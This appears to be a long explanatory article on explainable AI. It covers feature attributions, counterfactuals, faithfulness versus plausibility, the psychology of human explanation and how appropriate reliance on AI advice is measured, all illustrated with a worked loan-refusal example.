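# AI explanations as aids to trust, debugging and accountability

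## Kinds of AI explanation and the reasons people ask for them

An AI explanation is information meant to tell a person why an AI system produced a particular output. The research field that studies these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. It exists because most modern systems learn their own rules from data, often as a mass of numbers that nobody, including the builders, can follow from input to output. Engineers call such a system a black box.

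People want explanations of AI systems for many reasons, but three are common. Users want to judge whether to rely on an output. Developers want to find and fix faults in the system. People affected by a decision, or a court or regulator acting for them, want to hold a person or organisation answerable for it. An explanation that serves one of these purposes can be useless for another.

### One refusal, explained four ways

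Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a formula far simpler than a real lender would use. Everyone starts with 500 points. The formula adds 2 points for each thousand of annual income and 5 for each year in the current job. It subtracts 4 for each thousand of existing debt and 30 for each late payment in the past two years. The bank lends to anyone who reaches 440. Ana earns 45,000, owes 40,000, has paid late twice and has held her job for eight years. She scores 410, so the bank turns her down.

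A *feature attribution* scores how much each part of the input pushed the output one way or the other. For a linear formula like this one, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value:

| Feature | Ana | Average applicant | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 45 | 50 | +2 | −10 |
| Existing debt (thousands) | 40 | 30 | −4 | −40 |
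| Late payments | 2 | 1 | −30 | −30 |
| Years in job | 8 | 6 | +5 | +10 |

The contributions add up to −70, the gap between Ana's 410 and the average applicant's 480. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French review of these methods for insurers, gives a short proof that this holds for any linear model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) derives the same formula as a special case of SHAP, a widely used attribution method it introduced, assuming the features vary independently. In a non-linear model, a feature's effect depends on which others are already known, so SHAP averages that effect over every order of revealing the features.

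The numbers depend on the comparison group. If the average applicant earned 40,000, Ana's income would appear as +10 instead of −10, but her score would be the same.

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have to differ in the input for the output to change. Ana would have got the loan if she had owed 32,500, or earned 60,000, or paid late once instead of twice. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this form in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time. All three statements are true, so somebody has to choose which to give her, and only two describe anything she can still change. Income also matters more here than the table suggests, because a big enough raise would get her the loan even though income accounts for just 10 of the 70 points.

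An *example-based explanation* shows similar cases and their outcomes. It might show that three of the five past borrowers whose figures were closest to Ana's failed to repay. For a neural network, the usual method is to find the cases that are closest in the network's internal representation. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) compares this to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment. A loan officer can compare such cases with her own experience, but she learns nothing from them about the formula's weights, and the same five borrowers could be given as the explanation for a quite different formula.

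Finally, a *written explanation* gives reasons in ordinary language, and these days a language model usually writes it. Ana's might read: "We could not offer you this loan, mainly because of your existing debts and two recent late payments. Your steady employment counted in your favour." (Many language models also write out intermediate steps before their final answer. This *reasoning trace* is easy to read as an explanation too.)

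### Faithfulness and plausibility

Ana's eight years in one job earned her 40 points under the formula, 10 more than the average applicant gets for time in a job. If her letter had blamed those years, as a sign that her earnings had stopped growing, the explanation would have sounded plausible but been wrong.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties of an explanation. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the process that determined the output, and *plausibility* is how convincing people find it. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending and assumes the attached reasons are the ones the model used.

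The bad letter is plausible. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model on 32,581 loan applications, computed attributions with SHAP and a second method, LIME, and passed the top four factors to a small language model to explain in prose. They restricted the prompt in the ways the literature recommends. In the case they audited, the text still described three of the four factors as raising the risk when the attributions showed them lowering it. This is one case from a model with 2.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, so it is weak evidence of how often the failure happens. A much stronger model can describe the attributions correctly. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces a refusal letter by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in which every value, direction and ranking matches them.

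Even a perfect match of that kind shows only that the text agrees with the attributions, which are an approximation of the model. In Pratama and Tseng's system, SHAP and LIME shared about eight of their top ten features but ordered them quite differently (a rank correlation of 0.43, which could be chance). A letter that matches one method's ranking exactly can therefore contradict the other's. The evidence that an explanation reflects the model is weaker still when a language model makes the credit judgement itself and then gives its reasons. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) treats such reasons as unverified and checks them against SHAP, and *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) concludes that language models are better suited to wording attributions than to replacing the method that computes them.

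People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, for example by erasing the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail some such test, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information, and they call for grading faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because different tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary between tasks and models.

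### Models that people can read directly

Ana's bank could also show her the formula. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. The other explanations so far are all *post hoc explanations*, which are computed for a finished model that was not designed to be understandable.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks that post hoc explanation is the wrong tool when a decision can seriously harm someone. She argues that if an explanation always agreed with the black box, people could use the explanation instead. So if the black box is still needed, its explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reader doesn't know which ones.

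Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so a stand-in model can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never does. ProPublica's model therefore couldn't show whether COMPAS depends on race. Rudin also reports that three if-then rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict rearrest about as well as COMPAS does.

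Researchers disagree about how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off a myth for tabular data with meaningful features, and had not come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats her proposed rule that anyone who wants to deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions must first prove that no readable model comes close. Pratama and Tseng report that lenders see a large enough gain in accuracy over simple regression that they refuse to give up black boxes. For language models, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, including Rudin, accept in *Position* (2026) that nobody knows how to build a readable one, which often leaves post hoc methods as the only tools.

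Simple types of model can also be hard to interpret. Lipton observes that nobody can hold a linear model with thousands of features in mind, and that a linear model's weights can mislead. For example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes age. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" should be treated as a claim to test. Attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that give some words more weight than others, were considered inherently interpretable until researchers tested that claim and came to doubt it.

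### From MYCIN to DARPA

People wanted machines to explain themselves before today's black-box models existed. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections by chaining together if-then rules that experts had supplied. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by MYCIN's builders, the program's explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe had added a command that printed the current rule in program code, and the team realised that printing the rule in English would show a physician why the program was asking a question.

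In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues show how the finished version of MYCIN's explanation system works. When MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, the physician can type WHY. The program then lists its findings so far about the organism and prints the rule it is testing. This rule says that if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the larger goal of identifying the organism. Typing HOW shows the basis for an earlier conclusion, either a rule or the physician's own answer to a previous question.

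These explanations were about as faithful as an explanation can be, because the rule on the screen was the rule the program was running. But they didn't serve students well, because students needed the medical reasons why a conclusion followed from its premises, and the rules left those out. The builders eventually identified five overlapping reasons for explaining: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They linked persuasion to the physician's moral and legal responsibility for acting on the advice.

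Learned models made explanation harder because they have no rules to print. In May 2017 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a four-year programme with eleven teams building explainable systems and another studying the psychology of explanation. According to Gunning and Aha's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, the programme was meant to help end users, such as an analyst deciding which machine-flagged items to pursue. Teams had to test their systems on people, with and without explanations, and measure satisfaction, understanding, task performance and appropriate trust. The programme also assumed that the most accurate models are the least explainable, and illustrated this with a graph that Gunning and Aha call notional. Rudin criticises the graph for having no data behind it and no units on its axes.

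By 2021, DARPA's studies had drawn about 12,700 participants. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides by Turek, reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that their performance improved only if the task was hard enough for an explanation to help. The effort of interpreting an explanation could also make them do worse.

### Explanations for what?

Lipton complained in 2016 that researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant or why it mattered. He found that they used the word for several goals: trust, the discovery of causes, good behaviour in new conditions, useful information for a decision-maker, and fairness. Trust was itself ambiguous. If it just means confidence that a model is accurate, then accuracy figures should be enough and explanation adds nothing. He suggested that the goals all involve a gap between the score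 a model's builders optimise and what people care about once it is in use.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a rule for when explanation is necessary. Machines that sort mail by postal code don't need to explain their decisions, because mistakes do little harm and the problem is well understood. Explanation is necessary when a bank wants to lend fairly, because the bank can't list in advance every form of discrimination it would object to.

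They also proposed judging explanations by the task they serve, at three levels. The most demanding test puts real users on their real task: do doctors diagnose better? A cheaper one gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the explanation. The cheapest involves no people and scores some formal property, for instance how few features an explanation uses, and it is only worth anything if earlier human studies have shown that the property matters. The field has mostly stayed at the cheap end. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers from the three main machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. Some 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. (Conferences on human-computer interaction, which they left out, run more.)

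The same group asked 34 researchers and practitioners what their latest explanations were for, and allowed several answers. Twenty said trust, eighteen said debugging and three said regulatory compliance. The sample is small, and people who like these tools were probably keener to reply, but accountability seems to be neglected compared with the other two purposes.

**Reliance.** The person asking must act on the output, like the loan officer who sees Ana's score of 410. Reliance is what the officer does with the output, as distinct from trust, which is her attitude to the system. *Appropriate reliance* means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so more trust or reliance is not a success in itself. Suppose the officer knows that both of Ana's late payments were the bank's clerical error. The attribution shows her that they lowered Ana's score. Without them,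 Ana would score 470 and get the loan.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) measures an explanation's value by how much it improves a specified decision. It proves that an explanation has no value to an ideal decision-maker who has the model's inputs and prediction and knows how these relate to real outcomes, because the explanation is computed from what she already has. So if explanations help real people, they do so by helping them use information they would otherwise have missed or misused.

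**Debugging.** A developer cares less about Ana's case than about the pattern across thousands of applicants. Say the bank's past customers included many civil servants, who tend both to stay in their jobs and to repay. The 5 points per year of service might then reflect a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with it. Ana's +10 would be a faithful attribution, but it wouldn't reveal this problem. The developer needs to be able to find the fault, change the data or the model, and confirm on new cases that the fault is gone. A plausible explanation can make this harder by hiding the strange reasons the developer needs to find.

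**Accountability.** Ana, her lawyer or a regulator needs to find out whether the bank gave the real reason for its decision, and to act if that reason was bad. Lipton requires that an explanation make claims that could turn out false, and that people have a way to contest them and get the decision changed. Success means that a wrong decision is reversed or somebody has to answer for it. The counterfactual about owing 32,500 gives Ana a target, but it doesn't help her show that 4 points per thousand is too harsh or that the bank treats people like her worse than others. To show unequal treatment, she would need evidence about the whole model, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call global explanation, as opposed to local.

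*GFGE* (2026) concludes that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post hoc account automatically gives its recipient what they need. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an extreme case, a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, so the highlights would help them judge when to rely on the model, and their decisions would improve. But a developer who took the highlighted words for the model's reasons would be misled, and a bank that put them in a refusal letter would be giving its customer reasons that had nothing to do with the decision.

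## How people give and judge explanations

Researchers who build explainable AI have mostly relied on their own sense of what makes a good explanation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the people who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge which explanations will help others. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other, and drew four findings. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. They expect one or two causes, rarely the complete set. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. They explain in conversation, adapting what they say to what they think the listener already believes.

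### Why this and not that

Miller calls the event that happened the *fact* and the event the person expected the *foil*. People often leave the foil unspoken. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving it closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because the heat is a reason for doing either.

Ana's loan refusal has several possible foils. Suppose her colleague Ben got a loan from the same bank. He earns 40,000, owes 40,000, has never paid late and has held his job for six years, so he scores 450. Suppose also that Ana would have got the loan herself a year ago, when she owed only 28,000 and scored 453. The same formula then gives three different breakdowns of her 410:

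| Feature | Against the average applicant | Against Ben | Against Ana a year ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Existing debt | −40 | 0 | −48 |
| Late payments | −30 | −60 | 0 |
| Years in job | +10 | +10 | +5 |
| Total | −70 | −40 | −43 |

Debt has the largest score in the usual attribution for Ana's refusal, but it doesn't explain why Ben got a loan and she didn't. The late payments explain that, though they don't explain why the bank would have lent to her last year and won't now. An ordinary list of feature scores does make a comparison, but it is with an average applicant, whom Ana didn't ask about.

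A contrast also makes explaining easier. To explain why a picture shows a beetle and not a spider, you only need to mention the six legs, whereas a full account of what makes it a beetle would have to cover the eyes and wings too. But the system has to identify which alternative the person has in mind. It can't just read every question as "why this and not something else?", because answering that means listing all the causes again. Miller suggests asking the person, or guessing from what they would find abnormal.

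Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber don't accept that all questions are contrastive. In their view, people also ask plain questions out of curiosity, to see how a fact fits into the world. An auditor who asks how the bank's formula treats income is asking something like a plain question, and the formula itself is a better answer than any comparison with Ben.

### What else a list of scores leaves out

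Even after the foil is chosen, there are usually more causes than anyone wants to hear. People select a few, and they tend to prefer unusual ones. If nearly everyone in Ana's town owes 40,000, a loan officer would probably mention her late payments first, even though her debt has the larger score. A list of scores only ranks causes by size, so the reader still has to select the ones that matter.

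The table also can't show any cause that isn't an input. Suppose the bank raised its cut-off from 400 to 440 last week. Ana's 410 would have passed before then, so the new cut-off may be the most useful thing to tell her.

Miller argues that a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy people unless it comes with a reason why it holds. The scores do show that late payments lowered Ana's score, which is a cause of a kind, but they don't explain why late payments should predict failure to repay. The formula contains only a weight for late payments. A reader who wants a reason has to supply one, and the obvious candidate is that Ana is careless with money. If the late payments were the bank's own clerical error, that explanation is false, but nothing in the table would show this.

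Miller illustrates conversation with an invented exchange about a program that classifies pictures of arthropods. A person asks why it labelled a picture a spider instead of a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs. When the person asks how it got that number, it highlights the legs it counted. The person then points out that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program answers that it only classifies arthropods. That answer reveals a limit of the system that no attribution for the picture would have shown, and it came up only because the person could ask. Ana, the loan officer and a regulator would all get the same table, whatever they already knew.

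Miller concludes that much of the field's work has gone into extracting causes, which in many cases is the easiest part of explaining.

### The feeling of understanding

Psychologists have good reason to distrust people's own judgments of whether an explanation helped them understand a system better, even though asking them would be a natural test.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated their understanding of how 48 items work, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation, rating themselves again along the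 way. Ratings dropped after people tried to explain, and dropped further after the question. People overestimated their understanding more for mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil named this overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

The finding has held up. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. Its cause is less certain. The usual account is that writing an explanation of something exposes the gaps in a person's knowledge of it. But Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who had tried to explain a zipper also reported knowing less about how snow forms, which suggests that failing to explain one thing makes people more modest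 about their knowledge in general. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers another possibility, that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts produce what it does. For example, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people reading feature attributions. They trained a model on 614 real loan requests to predict the risk of default from seven features. Participants saw 16 requests at a time in a spreadsheet, with each cell shaded according to its SHAP value, and could draw new samples or try out invented applicants. Forty people did this with a moderator watching, and 107 did it alone online.

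The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 after seeing only the model's predictions, and at 4.75 after exploring the attributions. Both groups then answered eight test questions. Six asked them to predict the model's output within a 20-point band, and two asked which of three applicants it would rate riskiest or safest. The online group averaged 2.66 correct answers and the moderated group 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Taking the test hardly lowered their confidence. After seeing their results, 67% of the online group lowered their rating, and the average fell to 3.64, below its level before they had seen any explanation.

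So these people had learned something from the attributions or the predictions beside them, but far less than they thought. Some had used a few striking cases to form rules of thumb, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk", and missed that another feature also mattered.

Nobody in the study took the test without having seen explanations, so it can't show how much the attributions helped. Most of the overconfidence was there before participants saw the attributions. The scale also defined a 4 as understanding the relative importance of the features, which a person could honestly claim while still failing to predict a risk to within 20 points. Despite these weaknesses, the study clearly shows that a rise in self-rated understanding, which many studies of explanations report, can go with very little ability to predict the model.

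### Empty reasons

People may also respond to the mere presence of a reason. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes the classic experiment, in which an experimenter approached people about to use a university library's photocopier and asked to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

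| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Big favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and her co-authors concluded that people follow a script when little is at stake, agreeing to a favour if they are given any reason. When the favour would inconvenience them, they start to consider what the reason is.

Writers on persuasion tend to leave out the second row. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, traces the claim through a news story and a business book, both of which treat the word "because" as persuasive by itself. He also shows that the data are thin, with between 15 and 25 people in each of the six groups. The gap of 33 percentage points between giving no reason and giving an empty one has a standard error of 14. The claim that the effect is larger for small favours than big ones rests on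 a difference of 33 points with a standard error of 19.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, ran three copying-machine studies with 220 people and did not reproduce the result. People complied less when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were listening to the reason. She changed the wording and the conditions, so this was a partial replication. Langer's group replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous.

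*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten got no explanations, ten got empty ones, such as that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten got real ones, which mentioned calories and nutritional values and gave the system's certainty. Two people in the first group agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those given empty explanations and all ten given real ones. Eight of the ten people given empty explanations felt they had understood how the system processed the data, compared with six of the ten given real ones.

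The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did. With ten people per group, that difference could be chance. The empty explanation also had some content, because it promised people the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise rather than to the "since" clause.

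Another test had the opposite result. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers and gave some of them plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's prediction. People given these explanations were less likely to follow the AI than people given none. Participants leaned towards their own intuitions, and unlike an empty reason, a specific reason about a song gives a listener something to disagree with.

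These experiments show why comparing an explanation with no explanation is a poor test. A gain might come from the content or just from the appearance of having reasons. Eiband and colleagues recommend adding a group that gets empty explanations, like the placebo group in a drug trial. The experiments don't establish that any explanation is enough, whatever its content.

### The preference for simple explanations

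Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, ran four experiments on whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes. In a typical problem, a patient has two symptoms, which could come from one disease that causes both or two diseases that cause one each. Other things being equal, people preferred the single disease, and they switched to the pair only when it was about four times as probable. For example, if one person in a thousand has the single disease, each of the other two would have to affect about one in sixteen before people switched, assuming the two occur independently.

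Preferring a simple explanation can be reasonable, since two independent diseases in one patient are usually rarer than one. Lombrozo concludes that people use simplicity to estimate how probable an explanation is when they have no clear figures. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that the preference also depends on the problem. It was strongest when participants had to explain two independent effects with one cause or two, modest when they had to explain a single effect, and reversed under a third arrangement.

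With an AI system, however, an explanation is often simple because the designer made it so. A model may combine hundreds of features, and the explanation is short because somebody cut it to fit a screen. A reader who takes the shortness as a sign of truth is mistaking a layout decision for evidence. Even an accurate short explanation can leave out something useful. If Ana's refusal letter mentioned only her debt, it would be true, but she would never learn that one fewer late payment would also have got her the loan.

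### Should AI explain the way people do?

Miller's case for copying human explanation is that people seem built to process it, so that a layperson will find a contrastive answer more intuitive and more valuable than a complete one. That may be right about ease. But people explain things for several purposes, and Miller lists persuasion and the assignment of blame among them. He even allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be better, if the aim is to get someone to act in a positive way. A bank could use that reasoning to defend any letter that stops customers from complaining. (Miller himself has since proposed that systems present evidence for and against each option.)

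People may prefer one kind of explanation without learning more from it. Warren and colleagues (2023) had people use a system that predicted whether a driver was over the alcohol limit. Some read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk fewer units. Others read matching causal explanations, for example that he was over the limit because he drank many units. The counterfactual group reported more satisfaction and trust, but both kinds of explanation improved people's ability to predict the system's outputs by about the same amount.

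People also judge a system by how much sense its explanations make to them. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations that made more or less sense to a human. Those who saw the less sensible explanations underestimated the classifier's accuracy, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. A designer could correct this by making the explanations look more sensible, without improving the classifier.

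Explanations can still be short and natural. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, which is about science in general, Heck (2026) points out that every causal explanation is incomplete because any outcome depends on more conditions than anyone can list. He recommends treating explanations as provisional and using methods that can expose where they fail. By that standard, a selective answer is acceptable if the listener can find out where it fails. "We based our decision on your overall credit profile" doesn't meet that standard, but "You would have got the loan with no late payments" does, because the bank can check it by rerunning the formula with that one change.

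Miller's four findings therefore don't apply equally well to AI explanations. The finding about contrast applies best, because it concerns which question the person asked, and an answer about the average applicant doesn't tell Ana why Ben got a loan. Selection is useful but gives power to whoever selects, and a bank has an interest in naming causes that reflect badly on the customer instead of the change in its own cut-off. Satisfying the demand for causes is riskiest. If a model has learned only that two things go together, an explanation of why they do has to come from outside the model, and readers will probably prefer it to the truth. Conversation helps if each answer comes from checking the model, as when the bank reruns Ana's application with Ben's payment record, but not if the answers merely sound plausible.

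## How to measure whether someone relies on AI appropriately

People who read an explanation of a model often feel they understand the model much better than they do, so their own reports are weak evidence that the explanation helped. To find out whether it improved their decisions, researchers have to observe what they do with the AI's advice. These observations can also mislead, because a person can follow an AI more often without getting better at telling its good advice from its bad.

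### Trust and reliance

Most work on this subject builds on *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people use autopilots, industrial controllers and other automatic systems. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Relying too much on a system can be disastrous. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Relying too little on a system is wasteful, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

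Trust influences whether people rely on a system but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and someone with little confidence in their own judgement may follow a system they distrust. People with a trusting attitude can evidently still monitor automation carefully. Lee and See also report an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53% of its failures, while the others caught 19%.

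"Trust in Automation" (Lee and See, 2004) describes three ways in which trust can fit a system well or badly. *Calibration* is the overall match between trust and capability. A loan officer who thinks a model is almost never wrong, when it is wrong a fifth of the time, is badly calibrated. *Resolution* is how sharply trust responds to differences in capability. If the bank replaces a poor model with an excellent one and her trust barely moves, her resolution is low. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. She might trust the model more on salaried applicants than on self-employed ones, and less on everyone in the week after a faulty data update. If her trust is well calibrated but not specific, she trusts the model the right amount on average but still follows it in cases where she shouldn't.

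Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three kinds: how well the system has performed, how it works and what its designers built it for. Most explanations of AI outputs describe how the system works, so they may not tell an officer how often the model is right about applicants like this one, which is what the officer most needs to know.

Many researchers measure trust with a questionnaire, which is easy to run but a poor substitute for observing behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, how much people said they relied on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation). People reported relying on the AI more if they used its explanations and less if they used the underlying evidence.

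### Switching and refusing to switch

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring reliance with two rates. Each participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the person keeps their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. A perfect score is 100% on both. Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because those cases don't show whose judgement the person relied on.

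In a test of the measure, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's prediction, and half also saw the words that had pushed the prediction one way or the other. The highlighted words raised correct switching from 29.6% to 38.9%. Resistance to wrong advice fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Average trust on a seven-point questionnaire was 4.45 without the explanations and 4.40 with them, so the questionnaire alone would have shown no effect.

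Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations did more than make people defer, since deference would have lowered resistance significantly. But they have too little data to support this conclusion, because their test result implies a margin of error that allows for a fall in resistance of about ten points, as large as the rise in correct switching.

### One hundred loan applications

Suppose a loan officer reads 100 old loan applications and judges whether each borrower repaid. She then sees the model's answer and can change hers. Her first answer and the model's are both right in 56 cases, only the model's is right in 24, only hers is right in 14, and neither is right in 6. So she gets 70 right alone and the model gets 80. The advice can only make a difference in the 38 cases where they disagree.

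At first she switches in 18 of the 24 cases where she should, and holds firm in 7 of the 14 where she should. Her two rates are 75% and 50%. With the 56 cases that both got right, she ends up with 81, one better than the model. The bank then adds an explanation to each of the model's answers, which could affect her in different ways:

| | No explanation | Explanation that raises deference | Explanation that helps her discriminate |
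|---|---|---|---|
| Correct switches (of 24) | 18 | 22 | 22 |
| Correct refusals (of 14) | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| All switches, right or wrong | 25 | 33 | 25 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 81 | 81 | 89 |

With the explanation that raises deference, the user gains four correct answers and loses four. She is no better at telling when the model is right and she is wrong, or the reverse. Without the explanation, the odds that she switches to the model's answer are 3 to 1 when only the model is right and 1 to 1 when only she is. With it, they rise to 11 to 1 and 11 to 3, so the first is still three times the second. With the explanation that helps her discriminate, she still switches 25 times, but more of those switches happen when only the model is right.

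A bank that counted switches would therefore prefer the explanation that didn't help and see no benefit in the one that did. People can rely on AI more without relying on it more appropriately. Counting correct decisions is safer, but the bank would then miss the rise in deference.

That rise matters as soon as the model gets worse. Suppose that after a recession the 24 and the 14 change places, so that the officer is right more often than the model when they disagree. If her rates stay the same, she gets about 78 or 79 right without the explanation and 74 with the one that raised her deference. (She would get 80 by ignoring the model.)

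Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which an AI gave people advice with explanations. Participants differed in how readily they deferred to the AI, in some cases nearly as much as they differed in how good their judgement was. A person's accuracy with one AI is therefore a poor guide to their accuracy with another that makes more mistakes.

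### Measuring without a first answer

Many studies don't record people's answers before showing them the AI's. They only count how often people agree with the AI when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. Before the bank adds any explanation, the officer agrees with the model in 74 of the 80 cases where it is right, or 93%, but in 56 of those 74 the model only confirmed what she already thought. She rejects its answer in 7 of the 20 cases where it is wrong, or 35%. In 6 of the 13 cases where she fails to reject it, she had already made the same mistake herself.

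Researchers don't agree on the vocabulary either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, compares three scoring schemes. When someone starts with a wrong answer and switches to the AI's correct one, this counts as appropriate reliance in one scheme, correct AI reliance in another, and beneficial over-reliance in the third. The review finds little research on which scheme is valid in which field.

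A single combined score hides the most important distinction, which is whether people follow the AI when it is right or when it is wrong. If an AI is usually right, the score can go up just because people defer to it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed the AI did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, so the gain is not evidence that people could tell the two apart.

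Asking for a first answer has drawbacks too. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people may cling to an answer once they have given it, and that in many jobs nobody records a judgement before the AI's recommendation appears. Their method needs only three figures: how accurate the AI is, how often people follow it, and how accurate the final decisions are. The first two determine the range in which the third must fall.

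The officer ends up with the model's answer in 87 of the 100 cases: the 62 where they agreed from the start and the 25 where she switched. Someone who follows an 80%-accurate model that often could get anything from 67 to 93 decisions right, depending on which 13 answers they reject. Anyone who follows this model in fewer than 60 cases will do worse than the model alone, however good their judgement, because they must be rejecting more correct answers than wrong ones. For a model that is 90% accurate, that minimum rises to 80 cases, because there are fewer wrong answers to override.

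### Comparison with an ideal user

The two rates count every switch to a wrong answer as a mistake, but some of those switches were reasonable given what the person knew. If an officer knows only that a model is right for 90% of applicants like Ana, the officer should follow it for all of them, even though it will be wrong for one in ten.

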